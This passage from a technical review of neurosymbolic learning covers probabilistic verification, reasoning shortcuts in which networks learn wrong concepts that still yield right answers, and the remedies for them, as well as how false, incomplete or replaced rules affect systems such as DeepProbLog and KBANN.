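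Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, treat the network and the compiled rules as one long calculation. They start with a range for each pixel and work out the range of every later quantity, up to the probability of the answer. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and stopped cars, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. With $b$, $r$ and $c$ as the probabilities of braking, a red light and a car in front, the probability of obeying the rule is

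$$p = b + (1-b)(1-r)(1-c)$$

Suppose a disturbance could move $b$ between 0.6 and 0.8, $r$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and $c$ between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest value of $p$ is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. Because this is above 0.5, the method certifies the image as robust. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, since the method does not track how quantities depend on each other. A certificate is therefore reliable, but its absence doesn't prove that a disturbance would cause an error.

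On digit addition, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.001, the method certified 90.6 per cent of sums of two digits and 76.7 per cent of sums of five. Both figures are consistent with about 95 per cent of single digits being robust, so the decline again comes from having more digits to read.

For dashcam images, the certified share depended heavily on the size of the disturbance.

| Largest change to any pixel | Images certified |
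|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart. The largest disturbance in the table is smaller than that, whereas fog, rotation or a new camera can change many pixels by far more. Manginas and colleagues expect networks trained specifically for certification to allow larger disturbances.

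The driving certificate, like a shield that stops a car at red lights, depends on recognising the light. If one network misses a red light and the other outputs "accelerate", their outputs still satisfy the rule, so the method can certify the image.

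## Do the learned concepts mean what the rules say they mean?

The learned concepts often do not match the rules when the training labels cover only the answers. The system can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches correct answers using the wrong concepts. A shortcut is a consistent mistake on clear images that training reinforces, unlike a misreading caused by blur or unfamiliar handwriting. Faulty rules can also teach a network the wrong symbols, but shortcuts can arise even when the rules, labels and images have no faults.

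### Sixty readings of four digits

The survey by Marconato and colleagues uses two labelled sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads each image separately can fit the first sum by reading the images of 4 and 5 as any of the ten ordered pairs of digits that add up to 9. It can fit the second by reading the images of 3 and 2 as any of the six ordered pairs that add up to 5. Any of the ten pairs can be combined with any of the six, so 60 readings fit the training data and only one of them is correct.

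Suppose the network learns to read 4 as 9, 5 as 0, 3 as 0 and 2 as 5. Both training sums come out right, and so do new handwritten copies of them. But the unseen sum 4 + 2 comes out as 14, because the program correctly adds 9 and 5.

A million more images of the same two sums would still leave 60 possible readings, but new combinations reduce that number. An example of 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5 and the 4 and leaves six readings, and an example of 5 + 3 = 8 then determines the rest.

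In the driving example, a network that reports "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights always stops correctly. More dashcam images can't expose the confusion, because both concepts call for the same action. But suppose someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. When a person steps out, the network reports only a red light, so the ambulance drives on.

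Even before anyone changed the rule, the car's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would have been a red light that wasn't there.

### Counting the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an unintended optimum of training, where the concept extractor fits the training labels as well as any extractor could but its concepts differ from the true ones. Better optimisation therefore can't remove a shortcut.

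They also worked out how to count shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an input, such as (4, 5), and $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rules give for them. Let $\alpha$ be a map from the true concepts to the ones that the extractor reports, so that in the example $\alpha(4, 5) = (9, 0)$. The number of maps that get every training answer right is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in \mathcal{G}_{\text{train}}\big\}$$

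The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. $\mathcal{G}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of concept combinations in the training data, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps the network can represent. One of the maps counted is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each input has definite concepts and that those concepts lead to a single answer.

Four things affect the count. The rules determine $\beta$, the training data determine $\mathcal{G}_{\text{train}}$, the architecture determines $\mathcal{A}$, and the training objective sets the condition that a map has to meet and can add further requirements. The number of training images does not affect the count, so more data of the same kind need not help. He and Li's theorem, that a task is learnable exactly when its puzzle has one solution, rests on the same idea.

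The architecture can greatly change how many maps from true concepts to learned ones give the right answers. A network that takes in the whole input can replace any concept combination with any other that has the same answer. If $M$ combinations share an answer, it can do this in $M^M$ ways. Suppose the driving concepts are red light, green light and pedestrian, and the car may go only when the light is green and neither of the others is present. The car must then stop in seven of the eight combinations, so $7^7$, or 823,543, maps give the right action every time. For digit addition with all 100 pairs in the training data, the same calculation gives more than $10^{78}$ maps. If the network reads each image separately, only the correct map remains.

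The formula covers maps that give each combination one definite reading, but a network can also mix several shortcuts by spreading its probability over them. In probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, a task with no definite shortcuts has no mixed ones either. In fuzzy logic, whether this holds depends on the choice of operators.

### Checking a task before training

Developers can estimate the count before training. Bortolotti and colleagues released a tool for this in 2024 as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts. The tool reduces the problem to counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which fast approximate methods exist.

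In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) instead search directly for a second set of names that satisfies all the constraints. If the search finds none, the task has no shortcuts. They prove that this check is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method for either is fast in every case. On eight rsbench tasks, however, each search took about half a second or less. For four of these tasks, the table gives the number of concepts that a simple repair procedure had to fix by hand before only the intended names satisfied the constraints.

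| Task | Concepts to name | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that give every concept a different name | Concepts fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of two even or two odd digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (dashcam images) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |

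In the last two tasks, the procedure had to fix every concept, so the rules had not helped identify any of them. But the researchers used only a handful of made-up examples for these tasks, and full training sets might leave far fewer shortcuts.

MNIST-EvenOdd needs two fixed digits because its training pairs never mix even and odd digits, so knowing a digit in one group doesn't help identify those in the other. Only one shortcut keeps all ten digits distinct, and it swaps digits that are five apart. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which also makes 12, but it reads the unseen pair 2 + 4 as 7 + 9, which makes 16 instead of 6. Across all 100 possible pairs, a system with this shortcut would get the sum right for the 50 with exactly one digit below 5 and be off by ten on the rest.

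A quicker check is to swap two concepts and see whether every training answer stays the same. If it does, the task has a shortcut. But a task can have a shortcut even if every such swap changes an answer. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three symbols whose rules require only that each is one more than the last, wrapping round from 2 to 0. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, but moving all three up by one doesn't.

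When several sets of names fit the training data, a few well-chosen labels can be enough to identify the correct set. Suppose four symbols stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the training data show only that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight sets of distinct names fit. Labelling the first symbol leaves two of them, and also labelling the second leaves one. In other cases, people have to label every ambiguous concept.

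### Right answers from wrong concepts

The count shows only what a network could learn. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured what networks do learn by training three kinds of system on data that contained every possible combination of concepts. The tasks were adding two digits and telling whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s. For each system, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly and checked how many had learned a shortcut.

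| Task and architecture | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two digits, read together | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Either task, each symbol read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with correct rules and complete data, nearly every run learned the wrong concepts unless the network read the symbols separately. Most digit-addition experiments use separate reading, which helps explain why their systems learned the digits. But separate reading isn't always enough. Exchanging 0 and 1 changes the answer for three bits but not for two, so the earlier two-coin task still had a shortcut even though the same network read each coin separately.

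MNIST-EvenOdd is harder because the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. All the systems in the next table read the digits separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 100.

| System | Score on sums | Score on digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

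Two of the systems got nearly every sum right while misreading nearly every digit.

The same pattern appeared less starkly in real driving scenes. In BDD-OIA, the system must choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right, using 21 concepts such as whether the road is clear. The researchers trained DeepProbLog with different kinds of label.

| Training labels | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
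|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for overusing a few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions and concepts, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Training with concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by three. For some actions, the version trained only on actions predicted the same set of concepts regardless of the image. Concept labels corrected most of this, but not for left turns, where many annotations were wrong.

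All these scores come from test data that resembles the training data, and direct measurements on OOD data are scarce. The closest experiment described so far is the path-finding task of Richards and colleagues, where the system that signalled its answer with a single dot lost nearly all its accuracy under attack.

### What each remedy removes

The example with 60 readings gives a rough idea of how much different kinds of extra information help.

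| Added to the training data or objective | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A requirement that different digits get different readings | 36 |
| A label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the digit 4 | 6 |
| The sum 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| A label for one digit in each pair | 1 |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive, but they can fail even when they reduce the shortcut count to zero. Fixing one even and one odd digit removes every shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd. Yet when researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 in the 2023 experiments, the digit score stayed near zero for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and rose only to 21.5 for semantic loss. The count applies only to systems that have reached the optimum, and training apparently got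 stuck elsewhere. Also rewarding the network for using all the digits raised the scores to 88.0 for DeepProbLog, 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 41.5 for semantic loss.

A flexible network that processes the whole input at once can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so people may have to label every combination.

**Several tasks** that share concepts can replace concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of digits. With only the sums as labels, the digit score was zero for all three systems. With only the products it was between 38 and 78, and with both it was at least 98. However, each extra task needs its own labels, and not every task adds the right information. In the 60-reading example, sums and products together still leave the four readings given in the table, because swapping 4 with 5 or 3 with 2 changes neither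 the sums nor the products. The survey, however, describes them as enough to settle the example.

An extra rule can sometimes prevent the network from learning a wrong concept. If the rules state that a light can't be red and green at once, the network can no longer classify a pedestrian as a red light in a scene with a green light. This doesn't work for addition, because any further constraint would make it a different operation.

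**Reconstruction** has a second network redraw the input from the concepts. This discourages the first network from giving two different digits the same name, but it can still swap their names. Reconstruction needs no labels, but redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit. An easier alternative, contrastive learning, trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. This isn't guaranteed to work, and the alterations must not turn one digit into another.

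Reading each object separately takes little extra work when the input already comes in pieces, as in digit addition. In a photograph, a person must first draw boxes around the objects, or a detector must locate them and will make some mistakes of its own.

### Prototypes from a few labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, got far more out of a few concept labels by changing how the network uses them. Their network turns each image into a point in a space of many dimensions. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and the network judges a new image by its distance from each prototype:

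$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the point for image $x$, and $m_c$ is the prototype of concept $c$. If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4, 3 from the prototype for 9, and much larger from all the others, the network gives it a probability of 0.88 of being a 4 and 0.12 of being a 9.

In a system without prototypes, an image with no concept label affects training only through the rules, so the network can learn any interpretation that satisfies them. With prototypes, the image's effect also depends on how close it is to each labelled example. Training tends to move an image that resembles the labelled 4 towards the prototype for 4. If each concept's images form their own cluster, separate from the others, labelling one example per concept removes as many shortcuts in theory as labelling every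 image.

The researchers compared the method with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives the F1 score on the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward for using all the digits | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| The three above together | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

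Ten labelled images worked as well as any combination of the other remedies, and much better for semantic loss. The labels alone do not explain this, because ordinary networks pretrained on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies of them had digit scores between 39 and 55.

On a task with patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25 to 94, but pretraining on the labelled examples did almost as well, at 91. The score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none.

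On BDD-OIA, people labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images. The concept score rose from 8 to 16, but the standard deviation across runs was about 15, so the improvement could be chance. These scores are not comparable with the 2023 ones, which came from a different setup. With prototypes, the network merged fewer concepts. But street scenes show many things at once, and "the road is clear" has no typical appearance as the digit 4 does.

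Several papers from 2026 continue this work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) keeps the single labelled example per concept but works out which readings satisfy the rules before training, so that complicated rules don't make the training objective require more computation. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical statement and reports fewer shortcuts on variants of MNIST than with methods that rely on soft probabilities. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses no concept labels and instead favours concepts that fit an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate to each other.

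### Systems that report which concepts are uncertain

If a shortcut can't be removed, a system can at least indicate which concepts it may have learned incorrectly. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems do this badly because they tend to assign very high confidence even to the concepts they confuse.

Part of the reason is the common assumption that concepts are independent. Suppose the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, and the images show a 1 and a 0. The intended reading is (1, 0), but the reading with 0 and 1 exchanged, (0, 1), fits the labels equally well. A system that reflected this ambiguity would give each reading a probability of 0.5. A system that treats the digits as independent can come closest by giving each image equal chances of being a 0 or a 1. But that also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, so half the probability goes to the wrong answer. Training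 therefore pushes the system to put nearly all the probability on one reading.

The BEARS method gets around this by training several concept extractors, usually five to ten, rewarding them for finding different readings that all fit the labels, and then averaging their outputs. In the example with 60 readings, the extractors could disagree about all four digits. Once 5 + 5 = 10 was added, they would have to agree on the 4 and the 5 and could differ only on the 3 and the 2. NeSyDM uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, it matches or beats BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on OOD data.

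Both methods help people choose which concepts to label, but neither corrects the concepts itself. The survey reports that choosing this way works better than relying on an ordinary system's uncertainty. Developers can also use a simpler version of the idea to look for shortcuts without any concept labels, by training several systems and comparing their concepts. If accurate systems disagree, at least one has learned a shortcut, but systems that agree may all have learned the same one.

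### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does not make answers less accurate on data like the training data. It also does not stop a system from following its rules, provided the system keeps them at test time. That is enough if people need only the answers, the rules stay the same and the test data contain the same combinations of concepts as the training data. For example, a car that confuses two kinds of obstacle may be safe if it has to stop for both.

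The survey describes a similar case in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a gem and a pickaxe before going to a door. The agent can confuse the names of the two objects without any loss, because the task treats them alike. The confusion could matter if the agent later had a task that required only the gem.

The condition about combinations is easy to overlook. The sum 4 + 2 uses familiar digits and the same rule as in training, but the system still answers 14. Written rules are supposed to help with this kind of shift. Shortcuts also matter whenever people use the concepts themselves, whether to explain a decision, verify a safety property or build another system.

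A shortcut that only swaps the names of digits is easy to repair afterwards, because a few labelled images are enough to rename them. But in the reading that gives 14, the network calls both 3 and 5 a 0, so renaming can't separate them. Users who care about only a few concepts, such as pedestrians and red lights, can label just those.

### Concept labels count as samples

Needing concept labels weakens the claim that rules save training data, by an amount that depends on the task. Ordinary digit addition does not need them. If a network reads each image separately and sees every pair of digits, only one way of assigning digits to images fits the sums, so the savings measured for DeepProbLog did not depend on hidden concept labels. With prototypes, MNIST-EvenOdd needs only ten labelled images.

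The results on the driving data are less encouraging. Labelling 21 concepts in 126 images takes 2,646 judgements, and the concepts learned from those labels were still poor. In the 2023 experiments, training on concept labels alone gave a concept score of 60.3. Adding the action labels and the rules raised it only to 60.5, so the rules saved almost none of the labelling.

If a neurosymbolic system is given concept labels, its competitors should have them too for the comparison to be fair. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues included a model that predicts the concepts and some unnamed features, then learns to map these to actions instead of using written rules. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, while DeepProbLog with concept labels scored 68.2 and 60.5.

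## What happens when the rules are wrong, incomplete or replaced?

A false rule can be worse than no rule, but an imperfect set of rules often helps, especially if training can revise it. When the rules of a task change, a system with written rules can often switch to the new ones without retraining, provided its concepts are accurate and the new rules use only those concepts.

### When a rule is false

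Suppose someone adds a rule to digit addition that the two images never show the same digit. If all pairs are equally common, the rule is wrong for 10% of them. Suppose also that both images show a 4, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.95 of being a 4 and 0.05 of being a 9. The correct reading then has a probability of 0.9025, and the two readings with one 4 and one 9 have a combined probability of 0.095. A system that strictly enforces the rule discards the correct reading and gives the answer 13 a probability of 1.

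The rule also distorts training. If two 4s are labelled 8, the rule permits only eight readings, all wrong, such as 3 and 5, and training pushes the network towards them. The damage is limited in this case because 4 also appears in 18 pairs with other digits, and the network still learns to read it correctly from those. The rule permits no reading of two 0s labelled 0, so the network can't learn from them.

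Some programs can reach the right answer only from wrong symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found an example in CLUTRR, a dataset of short texts with questions about how two people are related. A large pretrained model extracted the right facts from one text, but the hand-written program couldn't deduce an answer from them. A network trained through a Scallop program instead output the false statement "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", which led to the right answer.

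The trained system extracted the correct symbols for none of the CLUTRR questions that it got right and the pretrained system got wrong. The researchers chose these questions because the two systems disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often the trained system misread the texts overall.

This differs from an ordinary reasoning shortcut, where the correct concepts would also give the right answer. With a faulty program, labelling the concepts can make the answers less accurate, because the network can't satisfy both the labels and the program. Better training methods don't solve the problem either. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) notes that when the rules are poor, worse answers can be a sign that training is working well, because the network has learned the rules more fully.

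### How false can a rule be and still help?

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, studied what happens when a system applies a partly false rule to a trained model's answers. Instead of ruling out forbidden answers, the system can divide their probabilities by $e^{\mu}$ and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. A higher weight $\mu$ means stricter enforcement. Let $V$ be the average probability that the model gives to forbidden answers, and $V_{\text{true}}$ the share of cases in which the correct answer is forbidden. The improvement, measured as the fall in the average negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, is at least

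$$V(1-e^{-\mu}) - \mu V_{\text{true}}$$

The first term is the gain from moving probability away from forbidden answers. The second is the harm from penalising the correct answer when the rule is false. Some positive weight improves the model exactly when $V$ is greater than $V_{\text{true}}$, that is, when the model's answers break the rule more often than the correct answers do.

Suppose a rule is false in 2 per cent of cases and the model assigns 10 per cent of its probability to answers the rule forbids. Dividing the probabilities of those answers by 5 reduces the loss by at least 0.048 or so, the largest reduction this formula can guarantee. At a divisor of about 143, the formula no longer guarantees any reduction. Strict enforcement makes the loss infinite, because it gives the correct answer zero probability in 2 per cent of cases.

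In the example with two 4s, dividing by 5 lowers the probability of the correct reading to 0.18 before rescaling. This is still higher than the total of 0.095 for the readings that give 13, so the system correctly answers 8. But an accurate digit reader already finds identical digits in about 10 per cent of pairs, which is how often they occur, so even a weighted version of this rule has almost no errors to correct.

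A penalty during training, by contrast, changes which model the system learns. Wang and colleagues show that penalising violations of even a true rule can lead to a less accurate model if the most accurate model available sometimes breaks that rule. The penalty can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, because it reduces the number of candidate functions.

Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, estimated how many labels imperfect knowledge can replace. The network in their analysis learns from labelled examples and from unlabelled ones for which the knowledge provides a target. Let $t$ be the error that people are willing to accept, and $Q$ the error of a network that learns from the knowledge alone. If $Q$ is no greater than $t$, the network needs no labels. Otherwise, if the labels are good enough, the formulas for the number of labels with and without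 knowledge have the ratio

$$\left(1 - \frac{t}{Q}\right)^2$$

Knowledge with twice the acceptable error reduces the labels needed to 25 per cent, but with ten times the acceptable error it reduces them only to 81 per cent. If the knowledge and the labels are both too poor, no amount of data guarantees an acceptable error. The analysis covers very wide networks and ignores constant factors, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

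Neither result covers OOD data. A rule that is false in 2 per cent of training cases could be false in half the cases out of distribution, and a weight for it chosen on the training data would then be much too high.

### An early test of imperfect rules

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that rules can help even when they are useless on their own. Their system, KBANN, turns rules into a neural network. Each rule's conclusion becomes a unit, with connections set so that the unit switches on when the rule's conditions hold. KBANN then adds weak connections to inputs that the rules don't mention, and trains the whole network on labelled examples. Unlike the other systems described so far, it takes symbols as input, in this case the letters of a DNA sequence.

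One task was to recognise promoters, short sequences that come before genes. The rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. Yet KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's with few training examples, and about four points lower with 80. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to come within five points of its own.

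The rules helped by identifying both the relevant letters and useful combinations of them. A network with the same structure but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary one.

Towell and Shavlik then damaged the promoter rules on purpose and trained the network again.

| Damage to the rules | Comparison with an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| Reversing conditions, so that "A" becomes "not A" | Worse once 30% were reversed |
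| Adding one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones | Still better |
| Deleting whole rules | Still better with up to 10% deleted |
| Adding random rules | Little effect |

They concluded that it is better to include a rule that might be useful than to leave it out, but that a completely false rule is worse than no rule. The network can learn to ignore an irrelevant condition during training, whereas a reversed condition biases it towards wrong answers. The test with random rules was easy to pass, because a rule with four random conditions matches only about one sequence in 256.

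Imperfect rules can hurt performance when data are plentiful. On a second DNA task, KBANN again started about 20 points ahead of the ordinary network but finished two points behind it with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a better solution.

A robot system that combined imitation with logical goals also tolerated some errors. In *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024), it performed worse when it misidentified symbols, but at 75 per cent symbol accuracy it still did better than systems that learned only by imitation.

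These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of false rules on OOD data. The DNA tests used sequences from the same collections as the training data. Training can correct a rule only if some examples contradict it, so a rule that is true of every training case but false elsewhere would stay unchanged.

### When no rule applies

What a system does when its rules don't cover a case depends on its design.

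| Design | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic program that treats anything unproved as false | It answers "no" | The original promoter rules rejected every promoter |
| Program executor | It gives no answer, or guesses | The CLUTRR program could not deduce a relationship |
| Extractor with a fixed list of concepts | It chooses a concept from the list | A digit reader classifies a minus sign as a digit |
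| Penalty during training | The network answers alone | A network trained with semantic loss meets an unfamiliar case |

A missing answer is the easiest failure to notice, while a default "no" is harder to spot and can look accurate. On the second DNA task, the original rules classified 61 per cent of examples correctly, although they found only 40 per cent of one type of site and 3 per cent of the other. Half the examples were neither type, so answering "neither" was often right. A program that reports "not proved" separately from "proved false" would show people where rules are missing.

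Missing rules also affect abductive learning. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* notes that an incomplete set of rules may neither prove nor disprove an interpretation of the input. Training then depends partly on chance and can fail no matter how well the system searches for interpretations.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue removed the label 6 from a digit dataset and tried to teach the missing digit through a rule linking 6s to rotated 9s. A network can satisfy such a rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. DeepProbLog classified 93.7 per cent of the rotated images as something other than 9, and it recognised none of the 6s. Its overall accuracy was still 87.2 per cent, because the other nine digits had labels. Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss also satisfied the rule without learning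 the digit.

Some logic languages let people write a default rule with exceptions, such as that a car stops at a red light unless a police officer waves it through. If nobody writes the exception, the system applies the default even when an officer is waving the car through, so it gives a wrong answer instead of none.

### New rules for the same concepts

Replacing a written rule can be as simple as editing one line. A system that adds two digits can subtract them once someone changes the operation, with no change to the digit reader. An end-to-end model trained on sums has no such line to edit, so it usually needs new training examples to learn subtraction.

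*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* applies this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent learns to reach a fixed goal on a grid. The network estimates the agent's column and row, and a written rule gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives column 3 a probability of 0.9 and row 7 a probability of 0.8, the expected reward for a goal at that position is 0.72. To set a new goal, a person changes the two coordinates in the rule.

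The agent can then plan in its learned simulator, or learn new behaviour by practising there, without further experience of the real environment. Purely neural world models must first learn a new reward predictor, for example from stored experience relabelled for the new task. The paper reports better transfer than with purely neural methods.

Replacing a rule works only if the system already has every concept in the new rule, recognises those concepts accurately, and acts in an environment that responds as before. The last condition holds when only the goal changes, but not when a wall is added.

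The old task may not have tested every distinction the new rule needs, as with the car that confused pedestrians with red lights before it was reused as an ambulance. On the grid, the reward for one goal depends only on whether the agent is at that goal. A network trained on that reward alone can confuse all the other positions with one another without any training loss, and then fail when the goal moves.

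Labelling the agent's position during training prevents this. If only some positions have labels, the network may predict a labelled position wherever the agent is, and the agent could receive a reward in the wrong place. The paper suggests discouraging overconfident predictions, but new goals still have to be in the labelled part of the grid.

Two older systems kept their perception and learned the new rule instead of being given it. Daniele and colleagues took a digit reader trained on addition and had the system learn a subtraction table from one example for each of the 100 pairs of digits. Writing the subtraction rule by hand would have made those examples unnecessary. Dai and colleagues moved a network that read symbols in addition equations to equations based on exclusive or. The transferred network was about as accurate as one trained from scratch but learned much faster. Keeping the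 learned rules and training new perception without symbol labels was considerably harder.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tests systems on new rules given as text. The premises contradict common knowledge, so a model that relies on remembered facts will answer wrongly. In the neurosymbolic system, a language model translates the text into logic and a solver draws the conclusion. These premises changed the system's accuracy less than that of language models answering alone, but its accuracy was lower overall. The researchers suspect that the language model needs more guidance to translate the text correctly. The solver can apply any premises it receives, so if the language model mistranslates one, the solver will reason from the wrong rule.

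### Hard, weighted and learned rules

The choice between kinds of rule depends on how far people trust their knowledge and how much data they have.

| | Hard rules | Weighted rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a false rule | Can exclude the right answer | Strong evidence can outweigh it | Training can replace it, if the data contradict it |
| Guarantee | Answers always follow the rules | Answers usually follow the rules | Answers follow the learned rules, which may be wrong |
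| What people supply | Complete and correct rules | Rules, and weights or data to set them | Candidate rules or building blocks, and enough data |
| Changing the task | Edit the rules | Edit the rules and perhaps the weights | Learn again, or write the new rules by hand |

Weighted rules can also settle conflicts. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe penalty logic, in which each rule has a weight and the system chooses the interpretation whose broken rules have the lowest total weight. Suppose "stop at red lights" has a weight of 5 and "follow a police officer's signals" has a weight of 8. If an officer waves a car through a red light, driving on breaks the first rule and stopping breaks the second, so the car drives on. If both rules were hard, no action would satisfy them. But with weights, the car may cross a red light whenever other rules outweigh that one, so nobody can guarantee that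 it will stop.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that rules built into a network's starting weights, as in KBANN, may disappear as training continues.

A system can also choose among suggested rules, a middle option between fixed rules and fully learned ones. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, tested this on a made-up task of predicting wildfire risk. Each of the 2,048 examples had a simulated aerial image and seven facts, such as whether it was windy. Three rules determined the true risk. The network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation from the risk labels alone.

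In one version, the system received the three true rules mixed with 12 plausible but false ones and had to choose among the 32,768 possible subsets. In others, it received all the correct rules, or one correct rule and candidates for the rest, or a few alternatives for each part of the answer. Performance improved as the system received more correct knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how well the system performs when none of the candidates is right.

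When a system learns its rules and concepts together, wrong rules teach it wrong concepts, which then support the wrong rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by alternating between training the network and learning the rules. After each round of network training, the system adjusts the evidence for and against each combination of concepts and answer. Suppose it gets 80 per cent of the pairs labelled 3 wrong, and its current rules allow four combinations of concepts for that label. Each combination then gets a weight of 20 against it, which the network's confidence in that combination can offset. The system then searches for a short set of rules that fits the weighted evidence.

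The system was about as accurate as systems that were given either the rules or the concept labels, and it needed far fewer examples than purely neural systems. People still had to list the possible concepts and supply the relations it used to build its programs.

Learning a rule is easier when there are few candidates. Upreti and Belle gave a system up to five operations to choose from, including addition, multiplication and taking the larger value. The system always chose the right one when its concept extractor was accurate. Its ability to identify addition held up when the noise level in the observed labels was 0.5, but had collapsed when the level reached 0.7.

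Finding the exact rule is harder when the system starts with no candidate rules. Bizzaro and Daniele also trained a system to recognise wins at noughts and crosses from pictures of finished boards, with handwritten digits in place of the marks. The best-performing version found the completely correct formula in only 4 of 30 runs.

A rule that fits every training example can still be wrong on new ones. If every training pair contains a 0, adding the digits and taking the larger one always give the same answer. A system that learned to take the larger digit would have perfect training accuracy but answer 5 instead of 9 when shown a 4 and a 5.

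## Do written rules still help when perception comes from a large pretrained model?

Written rules still help, but they add less accuracy when the pretrained model is strong. They help most when the model is small, when an answer takes many exact steps, or when people need a guarantee. On typed planning problems, the best language models now solve about as many tasks as the best planning programs, though they use far more computation.

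Pretraining affects both benefits that researchers expect from rules. In the digit experiments, the training examples mainly taught a network to recognise the digits. A large pretrained model has already learned to recognise many kinds of things from broad data, and people can reuse it for many tasks. It may need only a few examples in its prompt even without rules, so adding rules could not reduce that number by much.

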